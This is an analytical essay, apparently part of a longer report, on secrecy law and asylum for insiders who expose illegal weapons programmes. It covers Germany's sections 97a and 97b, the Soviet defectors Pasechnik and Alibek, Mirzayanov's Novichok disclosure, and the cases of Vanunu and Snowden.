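Section 97b deals with people who think a secret is illegal when it is a genuine state secret. The text is in Hessisches Kultusministerium's *Auszug aus dem StGB* (2025), a state ministry's extract from the code. Such people escape punishment only if they meet all of these conditions:

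- They were not to blame for the mistake.
- They acted in order to counter the supposed violation.
- Disclosure was an appropriate means of doing so, which it usually is not unless they first asked a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for help.

Officials and soldiers who learned the secret through their work must also have gone to a superior first. The same applies to people outside the civil service whom the authorities have formally bound to secrecy, who could include a contractor's staff.

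### An engineer with something to report

Suppose an engineer at a German company discovers that the company is secretly making nerve agent for the armed forces, in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other members of the convention do not know.

If the engineer tells a newspaper and is right about the programme, the disclosure is not a crime under the state secrets provisions. Arndt and colleagues state that section 97a does not cover publication, whatever its purpose, so even an engineer who wanted to embarrass Germany would be safe. But the exemption covers only the facts that make up the violation, and the engineer could still be prosecuted for adding lawful secrets, such as the air defences around the plant. The Reichsgericht's attention to individual details in 1931 illustrates this risk. A modern court would probably treat the number of illegal aircraft as part of the violation,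 but it would have to judge each detail separately.

Even if information is not a state secret, a person whom an official agency has formally bound to secrecy can still get up to three years in prison for disclosing it if the disclosure endangers important public interests. Brockhaus discusses extending section 93(2) to official secrets by analogy, but the section mentions only state secrets. The exemption also does not help an engineer who loses their job or whose family receives threats.

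Telling a foreign embassy is much more dangerous. The engineer could be right about the nerve agent and still go to prison for treason. The prosecution would have to prove a concrete danger of serious harm to Germany's security, which might be difficult if the embassy belonged to a close ally that only asked for an inspection. But an engineer can hardly predict what a foreign government will do with the information.

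There is a case for treating an embassy differently from a newspaper, because a foreign government can exploit a secret quietly, whereas publication lets German voters and courts respond as well. But the countries with a right to know about the programme are the foreign powers from which Germany is hiding it. The engineer may not tell them about the nerve agent directly, even though they may read about it in a newspaper that the engineer is allowed to inform.

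The code does not specify whether an international inspectorate, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, counts as a foreign power. If it does not, section 97a does not apply and the engineer is as safe as if they had gone to a newspaper. If it does, or if its staff count as intermediaries for the governments that will read their report, the engineer could face a treason charge for informing the body that checks compliance with the treaty. One sentence in the law naming the inspectorate as an authorised channel would remove the doubt, and would be a much smaller change than the treaty duty to report that Melman and Rotblat wanted.

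All this assumes that the engineer is right. The convention permits small amounts of nerve agent for research into protection, and someone who sees only one laboratory may not be able to tell such research from a weapons programme. If the work turns out to be lawful and a genuine state secret, section 97b applies. Going to the newspaper is then safe only if the engineer made a reasonable mistake, wanted to stop a violation and, normally, had gone to a member of parliament first. Going to an embassy would almost certainly not count as an appropriate means of stopping a violation, since it can be a crime even when the secret is illegal.

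An engineer who is 90% sure still has a 10% chance of falling under these stricter rules, so it is prudent to follow them from the start. For an engineer formally bound to secrecy, that means telling a superior, who may be running the programme. In the decision rule, telling a superior reduces the loss if the state identifies the engineer, but makes identification nearly certain. Going to a member of parliament is less risky, and section 97b makes members something close to an authorised channel, but they cannot offer immunity.

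The drafters wanted section 97b to stop people from abusing the new exemption by betraying a real secret and then claiming to have thought it illegal. Brockhaus nevertheless argues for deleting the section, partly because it conflicts with the principle that punishment requires guilt. German law normally treats a person who misjudged the facts as having acted without intent. A proposal before the Deutscher Bundestag (2016) also called for deleting section 97b, as superfluous. Insiders rarely see a whole programme, so the treatment of honest mistakes may matter more to them than the exemption itself.

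### Use in court and in other countries

There seems to be no well-known case in which a German court acquitted someone because a secret breached an arms agreement. Brockhaus tests the other half of the exemption, on the constitutional order, against the cases of Pätsch and Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor. But the court convicted Pätsch before the exemption existed, and Germany never tried Snowden. In 2015 federal prosecutors investigated two journalists from the website netzpolitik.org for treason after it published a secret paper on surveillance. As Tscheu recounts, the prosecutors dropped the case under pressure from the justice ministry, so no court ruled on it. An insider would therefore be relying on a text that judges have hardly interpreted. The lack of cases could mean that the rule deters prosecutors, or that Germany has had no illegal weapons programme to expose.

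Similar rules are uncommon abroad. American and British secrecy laws have no equivalent exemption. Arndt and colleagues noted in the 1960s that some countries define a secret by its official classification, so courts there cannot ask whether the secrecy was justified. Austria has a partial counterpart in section 252 of its criminal code. It allows people to publish secrets that reveal attempts to overthrow the constitutional order or end the country's neutrality, unless they intend to harm Austria, but it does not mention arms treaties. It also expressly forbids giving state secrets to intergovernmental bodies, so an Austrian engineer who wrote to an inspectorate would take a clearer legal risk than a German one.

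## Soviet weapons scientists who defected or spoke out, 1989 to 1994

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest germ weapons programme in the world. The convention bans such weapons, but it came into force in 1975 without provision for inspections. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemical weapons scientist, stayed in Moscow and described a secret class of nerve agents in a newspaper in September 1992. The Russian government prosecuted him for it.

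### What the West knew by 1989

Western intelligence services had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating for years. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, says in a PBS Frontline interview (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed there was a substantial secret programme. They had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons, and many academics doubted them. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes American officials asking to enter Soviet laboratories by 1986 and later correctly naming a weapons plant at Omutninsk.

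British analysts did not understand Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official business was civilian medicine. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. In his testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) gave lower figures of 40 facilities and about 32,000 people. The British analysts had also been unsure whether the Soviet Union wanted germs for the battlefield or for attacking distant cities. Davis remembers his heart sinking when he read the first report from Pasechnik, because it suggested that the germs were meant for cities.

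Biopreparat is evidence against Melman's argument that one leak is enough to expose a large programme. According to Alibek, it went fifteen years without a single defection. If it had averaged only 10,000 staff, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting in any year, the chance of this would have been about one in three million. The real chance per person must have been far lower, probably because few employees could travel and many did not know what they were part of. Pasechnik ran one of the main institutes, yet he told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he did not learn its work broke a treaty until after he had defected. A treaty duty to report violations would therefore have had no effect on him, which is a good argument for Bohn's requirement that governments publicise the law.

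### Pasechnik's trip to Paris

Pasechnik was director of the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, his staff worked with harmless vaccine strains and concentrated on processes and equipment for drying germs, milling them into a fine powder and spraying them from cruise missiles. He told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. Alibek, his superior, remembers a man of 51 who doubted that he had achieved much and dreaded compulsory retirement at 55, which could also have influenced his decision.

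Pasechnik defected in October 1989 during a trip to Paris to look at a French manufacturer's fermenters. (Urban says he defected on a business trip to Britain.) Alibek, who had approved the Paris trip months earlier without much thought, heard the story from Pasechnik's deputy. On the day Pasechnik was due to fly home, a colleague found him lying fully dressed in bed, with cigarette butts all over the floor, though Pasechnik did not smoke. Pasechnik hugged the colleague and said goodbye with the Russian word for a final farewell. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow when the colleague landed the next day.

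Urban's article, based on Pasechnik's first interview, does not mention Pasechnik's wife or anything Britain had offered him. British officers later told Alibek that Britain had hidden him in an old house on the coast. He may well have needed to hide, because at a meeting in Moscow a few weeks after he defected, a Biopreparat official proposed killing him. A KGB colonel quietly ended the discussion. Pasechnik lived in England until he died of a stroke in 2001, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001).

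Davis and his colleagues questioned him over several months and brought in the Americans early. Both governments then kept the matter from the public. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses the papers of a Soviet Central Committee official to reconstruct what followed. President George Bush did not raise the programme with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Malta summit in December 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Alibek dates the protest to late 1989, but a Soviet diplomat's notes of the meeting and a letter to Gorbachev the next day support the later date.

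Three days after the protest, Secretary of State James Baker handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme. Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it at Camp David in June. Officials met twice in Moscow to draft Shevardnadze's talking points for the Soviet reply, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

Alibek and his colleagues heard that the West had agreed to keep the defection quiet in return for a full reply. A former member of the Bush administration later told him that Western leaders feared a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms agreements. Alibek believed their discretion gave the programme two more years to develop weapons. The leaders' reasoning was defensible in 1990, but an insider who gives up everything to stop a programme has no control over how hard the receiving government pushes to end it.

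### Four sites in January 1991

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek had led preparations for such visits since 1988. His staff had written a manual of answers for employees to memorise, and a task force had spent the equivalent of $400,000 on a cover story that included blueprints for a fictional biodefence plant. The deception closely resembled the one at Dimona, except that these visitors had an insider's account to guide them.

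At one site Davis entered a steel chamber where the lights did not work. When a colleague passed him a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed his hand and held it for several minutes. The chamber's inner door was heavily dented, as if from explosions. Davis's hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit. At Koltsovo in Siberia, when the visitors asked about smallpox, their hosts stopped the tour for about an hour while they made telephone calls.

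None of this proved much by itself, since a country can also use test chambers to study defences against germs. Davis could interpret what he saw because he already had firm evidence of what the sites were for. The experts came home more suspicious, and the Soviet government maintained its denials until it collapsed.

### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, passed through Britain in early 1992, within weeks of the Soviet Union's end. Davis recalls in the PBS Frontline interview that Yeltsin told political leaders there he had discovered the programme was still running and would try to close it. On 11 April Yeltsin signed a decree banning offensive research.

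On 24 August, after the decree, the British foreign secretary and his American counterpart wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Their letter, which Urban obtained, mentioned work on producing a strain of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik had left almost three years earlier and Alibek had not yet arrived in America, so this information probably came from someone else. Urban suspected that Western intelligence had recruited new sources inside Biopreparat.

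In September the three governments agreed on further visits. The visits covered only the civilian side of the programme and, according to Alibek, had stopped by early 1994. Russia never opened its main military germ laboratories. In 1996 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still described Russia's 1992 declaration of its past work as "incomplete and misleading in certain areas".

### Alibek refuses to leave without his family

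Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov in Kazakhstan, was a doctor, an army colonel and, from 1988, Biopreparat's first deputy chief. He had developed a more potent anthrax weapon himself, and he knew far more than Pasechnik, who had not been involved in production.

Alibek says he had believed that the United States was running its own programme. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned. He says in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that a general had threatened to fire his subordinates in the delegation if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek's boss, Yuri Kalinin, claimed in a summary he added to the delegation's report that the programme existed. Alibek left the army in January 1992 and Biopreparat soon afterwards.

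He did not defect as soon as he resigned. He took a job with a Kazakh bank and did well, but his telephones began to crackle and policemen outside his building wrote down when he came and went. Kazakhstan's defence ministry offered to make him a general if he would run a new germ weapons directorate, and when he refused, an official threatened him. He writes that his real betrayal had been of his oath as a doctor, but by the summer of 1992 he also had good practical reasons to leave.

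A friend in the KGB told Alibek that the security services were not more worried because the friend had assured them Alibek would never live abroad without his family and would never get permission to take them. The friend was right on both points. Alibek had a wife, a 15-year-old daughter and two younger sons. He sent a Pentagon official he had met on the December tour a message through a Russian businesswoman who lived in New York.

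When he telephoned her from Malta that summer, she told him that the Americans were very interested and would welcome him. He received their detailed offer in a New York hotel in September 1992. American officials would arrange for him to work as a paid consultant on biological defence, but they wanted him to stay at once and would try to get his family out later. They reasonably feared that the KGB would stop him if he returned, and that they would lose the best source on the programme. But he would not leave his family in Moscow, within reach of the KGB, for any salary, so he refused and flew back.

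A few weeks later Alibek told his sons they were going on holiday to Almaty, in Kazakhstan. The day before they left, a KGB captain rang to ask for a talk, and Alibek put him off for two weeks. In Almaty he said goodbye to his parents. The family flew back to Moscow at night and waited in their own flat, so that anyone watching would think they had come home. They left for the international airport before dawn. Alibek has kept the other details secret to protect officials in several countries. The family reached the United States in October, the same month a new American law set aside visas for Soviet scientists.

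His escape protected five people. Friends later told him that the KGB had interrogated nearly everyone he had worked with, and the friend who had spoken frankly to him lost his job. A safeguard that covers only a spouse and children does not protect colleagues from this kind of retaliation.

### How much of Alibek's account to believe

American officials questioned Alibek almost every weekday for a year. Much of what he told them about Biopreparat matched Pasechnik's account and what the visitors had seen in 1991, and Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed. Alibek's account was therefore much better corroborated than that of the Iraqi chemist whom the CIA later judged a fabricator.

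Other parts of Alibek's account are weaker. He told Congress in 1998 that Soviet scientists had put genes from Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a brain virus, into smallpox in the late 1980s. In his memoir, published a year later, he wrote that they had done this in 1990 with vaccinia, a much milder relative of smallpox, and had then begun work on smallpox itself. He doubted that they would succeed and lost track of the project. He also warned of a combined smallpox and Ebola weapon, but conceded that he could not know whether one existed. Peter Jahrling, an American army scientist who attended some of the debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy".

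Alibek also told Congress that the Red Army had very likely used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops in 1942. He was born eight years later and based the claim on his own analysis of an outbreak. According to *On the Brink of Bacteriological War*, prominent scholars strongly dispute it. His memoir also says that Shevardnadze was outside the small circle who knew about the programme, but documents that Hoffman published show Shevardnadze taking part in discussions of the cover-up.

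Alibek had a financial reason to exaggerate. By 2007 he was raising funds for a drug factory and hoped to sell its products to the US government's emergency stockpile (Los Angeles Times, 2007). Legend of Pine Ridge (2009), a blog, quotes the same investigation as saying that officials still valued his description of the Soviet programme, although recent events had raised questions about his reliability. He seems to have been a strong witness on the organisation he had helped to run, but a much weaker one on wartime history and on experiments he had not followed to the end. One of his debriefers told him they wanted what he knew, not what he thought could happen. Alibek found this frustrating, but it was the right rule for a source whose new career depended on the threat he described.

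### Mirzayanov stays in Moscow

Mirzayanov had worked for almost thirty years at the state institute that developed chemical weapons and headed its counterintelligence department, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he had signed an oath of silence when he joined and that even naming his workplace counted as betraying a secret.

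In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had created a new nerve agent, one of those now known as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". Negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention less than two weeks earlier. Asked later why he had risked prison, Mirzayanov told the American writer David Wise, "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise." *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan 1994), a US senator's speech on the case, includes Wise's article.

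Nobody seems to have offered Mirzayanov asylum or money before he spoke out. He treated the matter as a fight to win inside Russia and said he would continue even if the police arrested him again. If the institute had already fired him, as Arab News reports, he also had less to lose than Alibek. But the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) reports that the institute fired him after the article.

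Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him for 11 days. He had no job, so he, his wife and their two young children lived on small grants from human rights organisations. Chemical weapons were not on Russia's list of state secrets when he published, but the prime minister added them retroactively in March 1993. Mirzayanov refused to take part in his closed trial, which began in January 1994, because the constitution forbade prosecutions under secret laws. The authorities then jailed him again.

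The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said publicly that it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about a breach of a treaty obligation. Mirzayanov's legal position was weaker than this implied. Russia did not sign the convention until 1993, and it was not in force even when the trial began, so Germany's exemption for breaches of arms agreements might not have covered him either. In an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, the American journalist Will Englund recalled General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament, telling him that Russia had followed the agreed rules. The government argued that it could do defensive research and did not have to report an agent it was not stockpiling.

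By accusing the writer of revealing a secret, prosecutors confirmed that the secret existed, as had happened in the Weltbühne trial. Foreign experts could therefore tell that the article was broadly true without inspecting the institute.

On 11 March 1994 the prosecutor general's office announced that it had dropped the charges against Mirzayanov. Washington had protested repeatedly, and the foreign minister had said a week earlier that Yeltsin was eager for the case to end. A Moscow court later awarded Mirzayanov 30 million rubles, about $15,500, for what he had been through, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*, but another ruling overturned the award. He eventually moved to the United States.

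Mirzayanov's disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention for a long time. The convention bans any poison intended as a weapon, but its lists of named chemicals determine much of what members must routinely declare and what inspectors check. Members added Novichok agents to those lists only in November 2019, 27 years after his article and more than a year after attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Mirzayanov had not published any formulae in 1992, which was responsible and probably helped his defence, but it left negotiators without a specific chemical to list.

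### Protection and the Soviet collapse

Pasechnik defected about two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, when the KGB was still fully operating, so the Soviet collapse cannot explain his decision. He needed a foreign trip and a country willing to hide him. If he really left his wife behind without a plan to get her out, his case also shows that some insiders will defect before their families are safe.

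The two causes are easier to separate in Alibek's case. The collapse gave him several reasons to leave and made leaving possible, since he could resign, go into business and travel to New York. But in September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union ended, he was in New York with an offer of safety and paid work for himself, and he went home. He changed his decision only when his family had a way out.

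Mirzayanov had no protection when he spoke. He depended on a newspaper that would print the story, a constitution he could quote to his judges and a president who wanted American goodwill. The Soviet Union had mostly lacked these, but even in post-Soviet Russia he went to prison twice.

The Soviet collapse does more to explain how Moscow responded to the disclosures. Pasechnik's information led to protests and visits, and Alibek says the resulting pressure caused Moscow to start dismantling the programme while Gorbachev was still in power. But Gorbachev's government never admitted what it had done. It was easier for Yeltsin to admit it, because he could blame his predecessors and the British and Americans already knew enough to make another denial pointless. He had much less power over the army, which kept its germ laboratories closed to inspectors and promoted the commanders of the three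 main laboratories to general between 1992 and 1994.

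## Vanunu and Snowden: secrecy law and the limits of asylum

Mordechai Vanunu and Edward Snowden took their secrets to newspapers, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek had gone to governments that wanted their information and could protect them. Most of the countries that might have sheltered Vanunu and Snowden were allies of the state each man had exposed. Vanunu served 18 years in an Israeli prison and still cannot leave Israel. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013, after several democracies turned down his requests for asylum.

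### Vanunu's disclosure and abduction

Vanunu became a technician at Dimona in 1976. The Supreme Court of Israel (2004) gave the official account of what he did there when it ruled on the restrictions he faced after prison. About two years before he left, he decided to publish what he knew. On night shifts he entered departments that were off limits to him and photographed documents, some of which he did not understand. His politics had moved to the left during the 1982 Lebanon war, and his resentment grew when he found his name on a list of planned layoffs. He resigned in late 1985 and travelled to Australia, where a journalist put him in touch with Peter Hounam of the *Sunday Times*.

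Hounam brought Vanunu to London in September 1986. According to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), two nuclear experts, Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor, needed weeks to check his story. His information suggested that Israel had enough plutonium for up to 150 weapons and was producing tritium, which boosts the power of a bomb. Informed people in Britain and the United States already knew much of this, but the public did not.

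The checking made the story credible, but it also gave Israel time. A go-between had reportedly offered to help the Israeli consulate in Australia track down a "traitor", hoping for money. On 7 September Israeli security officers questioned Vanunu's older brother at his carpentry shop in Beersheba. The newspaper later showed some of the photographs to the Israeli embassy in London to get a response. An inspectorate's checks would also give the accused government time, since Portnoy's procedure for citizen reports involves asking that government to explain itself. A source therefore needs protection starting at the first interview, before anyone knows whether the information is true.

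Vanunu had only a newspaper to protect him. A Mossad agent posing as an American tourist called Cindy persuaded him to fly to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him on 30 September and put him on a ship to Israel. The *Sunday Times* published his story on 5 October, while he was at sea. He later wrote on his hand how he had been brought to Israel, and held it against the window of the van taking him to court so that the press could read it.

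### The sentence and the restrictions

A Jerusalem court tried Vanunu in secret. In March 1988 it convicted him of aiding the enemy in war, and of collecting and passing on secret information with intent to harm state security, although he had dealt with a British newspaper, not an enemy. The court sentenced him to 18 years, and he spent 11 of them in solitary confinement. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, were responsible for the isolation.

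Two days before Vanunu's release in April 2004, the Israeli authorities issued two new orders. The interior minister banned him from leaving Israel for a year. The army's home front commander, using emergency regulations left over from British rule, barred him for six months from going within 500 metres of airports and border crossings, entering embassies or communicating with foreigners without permission. The commander also forbade him to talk to anyone about his work at Dimona, according to Human Rights Watch (2004).

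Vanunu challenged the orders, but the court rejected his petition in July 2004 and gave serious reasons for secrecy. Guards had searched his cell and found notebooks in which he had redrawn Dimona's structures and processes from memory, along with English translations of his Hebrew notes. In separate letters from prison, he promised to publish every secret he had, offered to work for foreign espionage agencies, and wrote that he expected a million dollars for an exclusive interview or a book deal.

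Vanunu's lawyers said that he had drawn the diagrams to exercise his memory in isolation, and that he had already told the *Sunday Times* everything. Barnaby, who had questioned him in 1986, supported the second claim in writing. The judges then heard the state's experts without Vanunu or his lawyers present, an arrangement the lawyers had accepted. They concluded that some of the material in the notebooks had never appeared anywhere.

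This was a reasonable basis for a temporary ban on publishing technical details. Instructions for making weapons material can stay useful to other countries for decades, long after a list of aircraft has lost its value. But the judges also held against Vanunu a letter in which he hoped to testify about Israel's nuclear secrets to the "International Agency in Vienna", presumably the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizen reporting would require insiders to do exactly this. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had no treaty to cite in his defence.

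This reasoning also gives the restrictions no obvious end date, because an insider who remembers the secrets remains a risk for life. In December 2019, when Vanunu's information was more than 30 years old, the Supreme Court again refused to lift the restrictions, citing a near certainty that he would publish if they ended. Amnesty International (2014) objected that these were not parole conditions, since he had served his full sentence. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for contact with foreigners.

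In July 2024 Vanunu posted online that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year and that he would write again only when he was free. The account he used has since disappeared. No later order seems to be public, but Hall wrote in September 2026 that Vanunu still could not leave Israel.

### Norway's refusal

Vanunu asked Norway for asylum within days of leaving prison. The government turned him down because he had applied from Israel, and its rules required applicants to be in Norway. Erna Solberg, the minister responsible, also said the decision rested on foreign policy, according to Ynet News' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request*. She told reporters Norway did not intend to invite him "as an extraordinary measure".

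In 2008 the Norwegian press reported that Solberg had overruled the immigration authority. Space War's *Israeli nuclear whistleblower still wants asylum in Norway* cites media reports that Vanunu had met all the conditions for asylum. A document released that year showed Solberg's concern that getting him out might look like an act against Israel and damage Norway's role in Middle East diplomacy. She defended the decision. The territorial rule existed, and Sweden gave the same reason for refusing him, but if the immigration authority was ready to make an exception, the rule cannot have decided the case.

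Vanunu applied to Norway again in 2008, when a different government was in office. The Irish Times' *Israeli dissident seeks Norway asylum* quotes the new minister as saying it was "not timely" to consider him for refugee status, since he could not leave Israel. Norwegian PEN, a writers' organisation, applied on his behalf through ordinary immigration. PEN complains in *Is the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI) breaking Norwegian law?* that the directorate would not decide that application either, because he did not have permission to leave Israel.

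The Local's *Norway agrees to host Israeli nuclear whistleblower* (2017) reports that Norway's immigration agency eventually approved family reunification for Vanunu and Kristin Joachimsen, a Norwegian professor he had married in 2015. Israel did not let him leave. If Norway had granted him asylum in 2004, Israel would probably still have kept him from leaving, although it would have been under more pressure to let him go. An offer would have helped him far more in September 1986, when he was in London and could have boarded a plane to Oslo.

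### Snowden's 21 applications

Snowden worked in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), and gave journalists documents about the NSA's mass surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. He did not expose a weapons programme, but few people have tested asylum for insiders as publicly as he did.

He left for Hong Kong on 20 May 2013, about two weeks before the first article, as CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts* (2026) records. American prosecutors charged him with espionage and theft of government property. On 23 June he flew to Moscow, and the United States revoked his passport, which left him in the airport's transit area for 39 days. He sent asylum requests to 21 countries. Williams, in *Edward Snowden's asylum requests*, collected their answers for the Los Angeles Times:

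| Answer by late July 2013 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Offered asylum | Venezuela, Bolivia; Nicaragua "if the circumstances permit" |
| Let him enter while it considered the request | Russia |
| Ineligible because he was not on their territory | Austria, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland |
| Refused | France, Germany, India, Italy, Poland |
| Refused in effect | Brazil, China |
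| No answer, or unclear | Cuba, Ecuador |

Eight of the 21 countries used the territorial rule that had stopped Vanunu, which Williams calls a technical barrier that spared them a decision. Poland also said the request did not meet its requirements, and its foreign minister added that he would not have recommended approval even if it had, according to South China Morning Post's *Snowden asks 19 more countries for asylum*. Norway rejected the application on formal grounds, but its Ministry of Justice and the Police said in *Comment on rejection of Snowden's application* (2013) that it had found "no important reasons of national or foreign policy interest to intervene". This wording implies that the ministry could have chosen to intervene.

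The three governments that offered Snowden asylum were all on poor terms with the United States, and he had no safe way to reach them. In early July, France and other European countries closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane on its way home from Moscow because of a false rumour that Snowden was on board. The plane landed in Vienna.

Russia was the remaining option. President Vladimir Putin required Snowden to stop publishing material that harmed the United States, and Snowden withdrew his request. He renewed it on 12 July, after 19 days in the airport. Russia gave him a year's temporary asylum on 1 August and later permanent residence. He became a citizen in 2022, according to Fakti.bg's *Edward Snowdens lawyer*. His partner, Lindsay Mills, joined him in Moscow. They married in 2017 and have two children, and she applied for Russian citizenship in January 2025.

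Snowden therefore ended up with safety and his family, which is more than Vanunu got. But he depends on Russia, the state that had prosecuted Mirzayanov, and this has let his critics call him a defector ever since. The European democracies insisted that he apply for asylum in person, which left him in the only country where he could. A pardon does not look close. Net.hr's *Trump će otvoriti Pandorinu kutiju ako povuče ovaj potez?* found renewed speculation about one, but no formal step towards it.

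### How refugee law treats an insider

Each part of the legal definition of a refugee can be an obstacle for an insider, such as a chemist who has exposed a secret nerve agent plant and fears prison at home. Article 1A of the 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. They must also be unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to rely on their own country's protection.

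The chemist must leave their own country before the Convention protects them. Other governments may admit people who are still at home, but the Convention does not oblige them to. An embassy does not count as foreign soil, and in 1950 the International Court of Justice rejected a general right to asylum in embassies, though Latin American countries have a tradition of granting it. Ecuador sheltered Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in its London embassy from 2012, but withdrew his asylum in 2019, and British police carried him out. Once the chemist is abroad, Article 33 forbids the host country to send them back to persecution.

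The fear must be well founded, but persecution need not be likely. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court accepted that a one-in-ten chance could be enough. Most insiders whose names are known would pass this test, since their government has usually announced that it wants to arrest them.

It is harder to show that arrest would be persecution. Under the handbook of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, people fleeing punishment for an ordinary crime are not normally refugees. Every state may protect some secrets, and a fair trial for breaking a secrecy law is prosecution rather than persecution. It can become persecution if the punishment is excessive, the trial is unfair, or the state applies the law only to its critics. Vanunu's secret trial and 11 years of isolation would have given him a good argument, but an American facing a public jury trial has a weaker one.

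A Canadian case suggests another argument for the chemist. In *Zolfagharkhani v. Canada* (1993), an Iranian conscript deserted because he believed Iran would use chemical weapons against Kurds. Punishing deserters is normally lawful, but the Federal Court of Appeal held that punishing a man for refusing to take part in chemical warfare was persecution for political opinion. A lawyer could argue that the same applies to someone who exposes such weapons. The argument is good but untested, and exposing a crime differs from refusing to help with one because it may also reveal legitimate secrets.

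The chemist's past may also count against them. Article 1F denies refugee status to people when there are serious reasons for considering that they have committed war crimes, crimes against humanity or serious non-political crimes. In *Ezokola* (2013), Canada's Supreme Court limited complicity to people who voluntarily and knowingly made a significant contribution to a group's crimes. A chemist whose nerve agent the army had used on a village might be excluded under that test. One whose product stayed in storage probably would not be, since secret production is usually a treaty violation and not in itself a war crime. Article 1F has no exception for valuable witnesses, so it can exclude the people who know most. The UN Convention against Torture still forbids sending them back to be tortured, but it does not give them refugee status.

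Offering asylum as an incentive is awkward if officials suspect that the insider acted to get it. Under Norwegian law, officials can deny refugee status to applicants who acted mainly to obtain a residence permit. The Supreme Court of Norway examined whether this exception was compatible with the Convention, in the case of an Ethiopian who said his government wanted him for belonging to an opposition movement.

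The chemist's relatives are in the weakest position. While they are still in their own country they cannot be refugees, however much danger they are in, and the Convention gives nobody a right to bring them out. The conference that adopted it only recommended that governments keep families together. National laws usually let a refugee bring a spouse and young children. In the United States, a person with asylum can apply to bring a spouse and unmarried children under 21, but not parents, brothers or sisters. Alibek took his wife and children with him, but he would not have been able to use this process to bring the parents he left in Almaty. Relatives who escape on their own can sometimes claim asylum as members of a persecuted family.

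These protections have recently become less dependable. Britain stopped taking new applications for refugee family reunion in September 2025. In late November 2025, the US immigration service suspended its asylum decisions after a shooting in Washington. Under European Union rules that began to apply in June 2026, officials must use a fast border procedure for applicants they consider a security danger, and they could easily see a weapons scientist as one. A government that wants insiders to come forward cannot safely rely on the ordinary asylum system to protect them. Some American laws reserve special visas for people with information about weapons.

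### Exposing wrongdoing as a political opinion

The persecution the chemist faces must also be for one of the listed reasons, and usually only political opinion fits. Courts have accepted that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion, even if the person belongs to no party. In *Klinko v. Canada* (2000), a Ukrainian businessman had complained about bribery among customs officials and then suffered beatings and threats. The Canadian government argued that his complaint was not political because Ukraine did not officially approve of bribery. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that it was enough that the complaint concerned a matter in which "the machinery of state" might be engaged.

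The same year, in *Grava v. INS*, an American appeals court considered the case of a customs officer from the Philippines who had reported smuggling by well-connected colleagues. It held that whistleblowing is not always political, but can be when directed at corrupt government officials. In 2011 the US Board of Immigration Appeals added that applicants must also show that their opinion was a central reason for the persecution. An official who attacks a whistleblower only to protect his own income may not care about the whistleblower's opinions.

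This last requirement is the main obstacle when the disclosed information is secret. The government will say that it is punishing the chemist for breaking an oath, and would do the same to someone who sold the formula for money. The chemist would need evidence that the government has another motive, such as unusually harsh treatment or a failure to punish officials who leak with permission. There seems to be no leading decision that grants asylum to someone specifically for disclosing a classified weapons programme. The successful cases concern bribery and smuggling, which no state openly claims a right to keep secret. Ecuador gave refugee status to Alexander Barankov, a former officer from Belarus who had accused its police of corruption, and twice refused to extradite him, but his disclosures did not concern a weapons programme either.

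### What cleared staff in the United States may do

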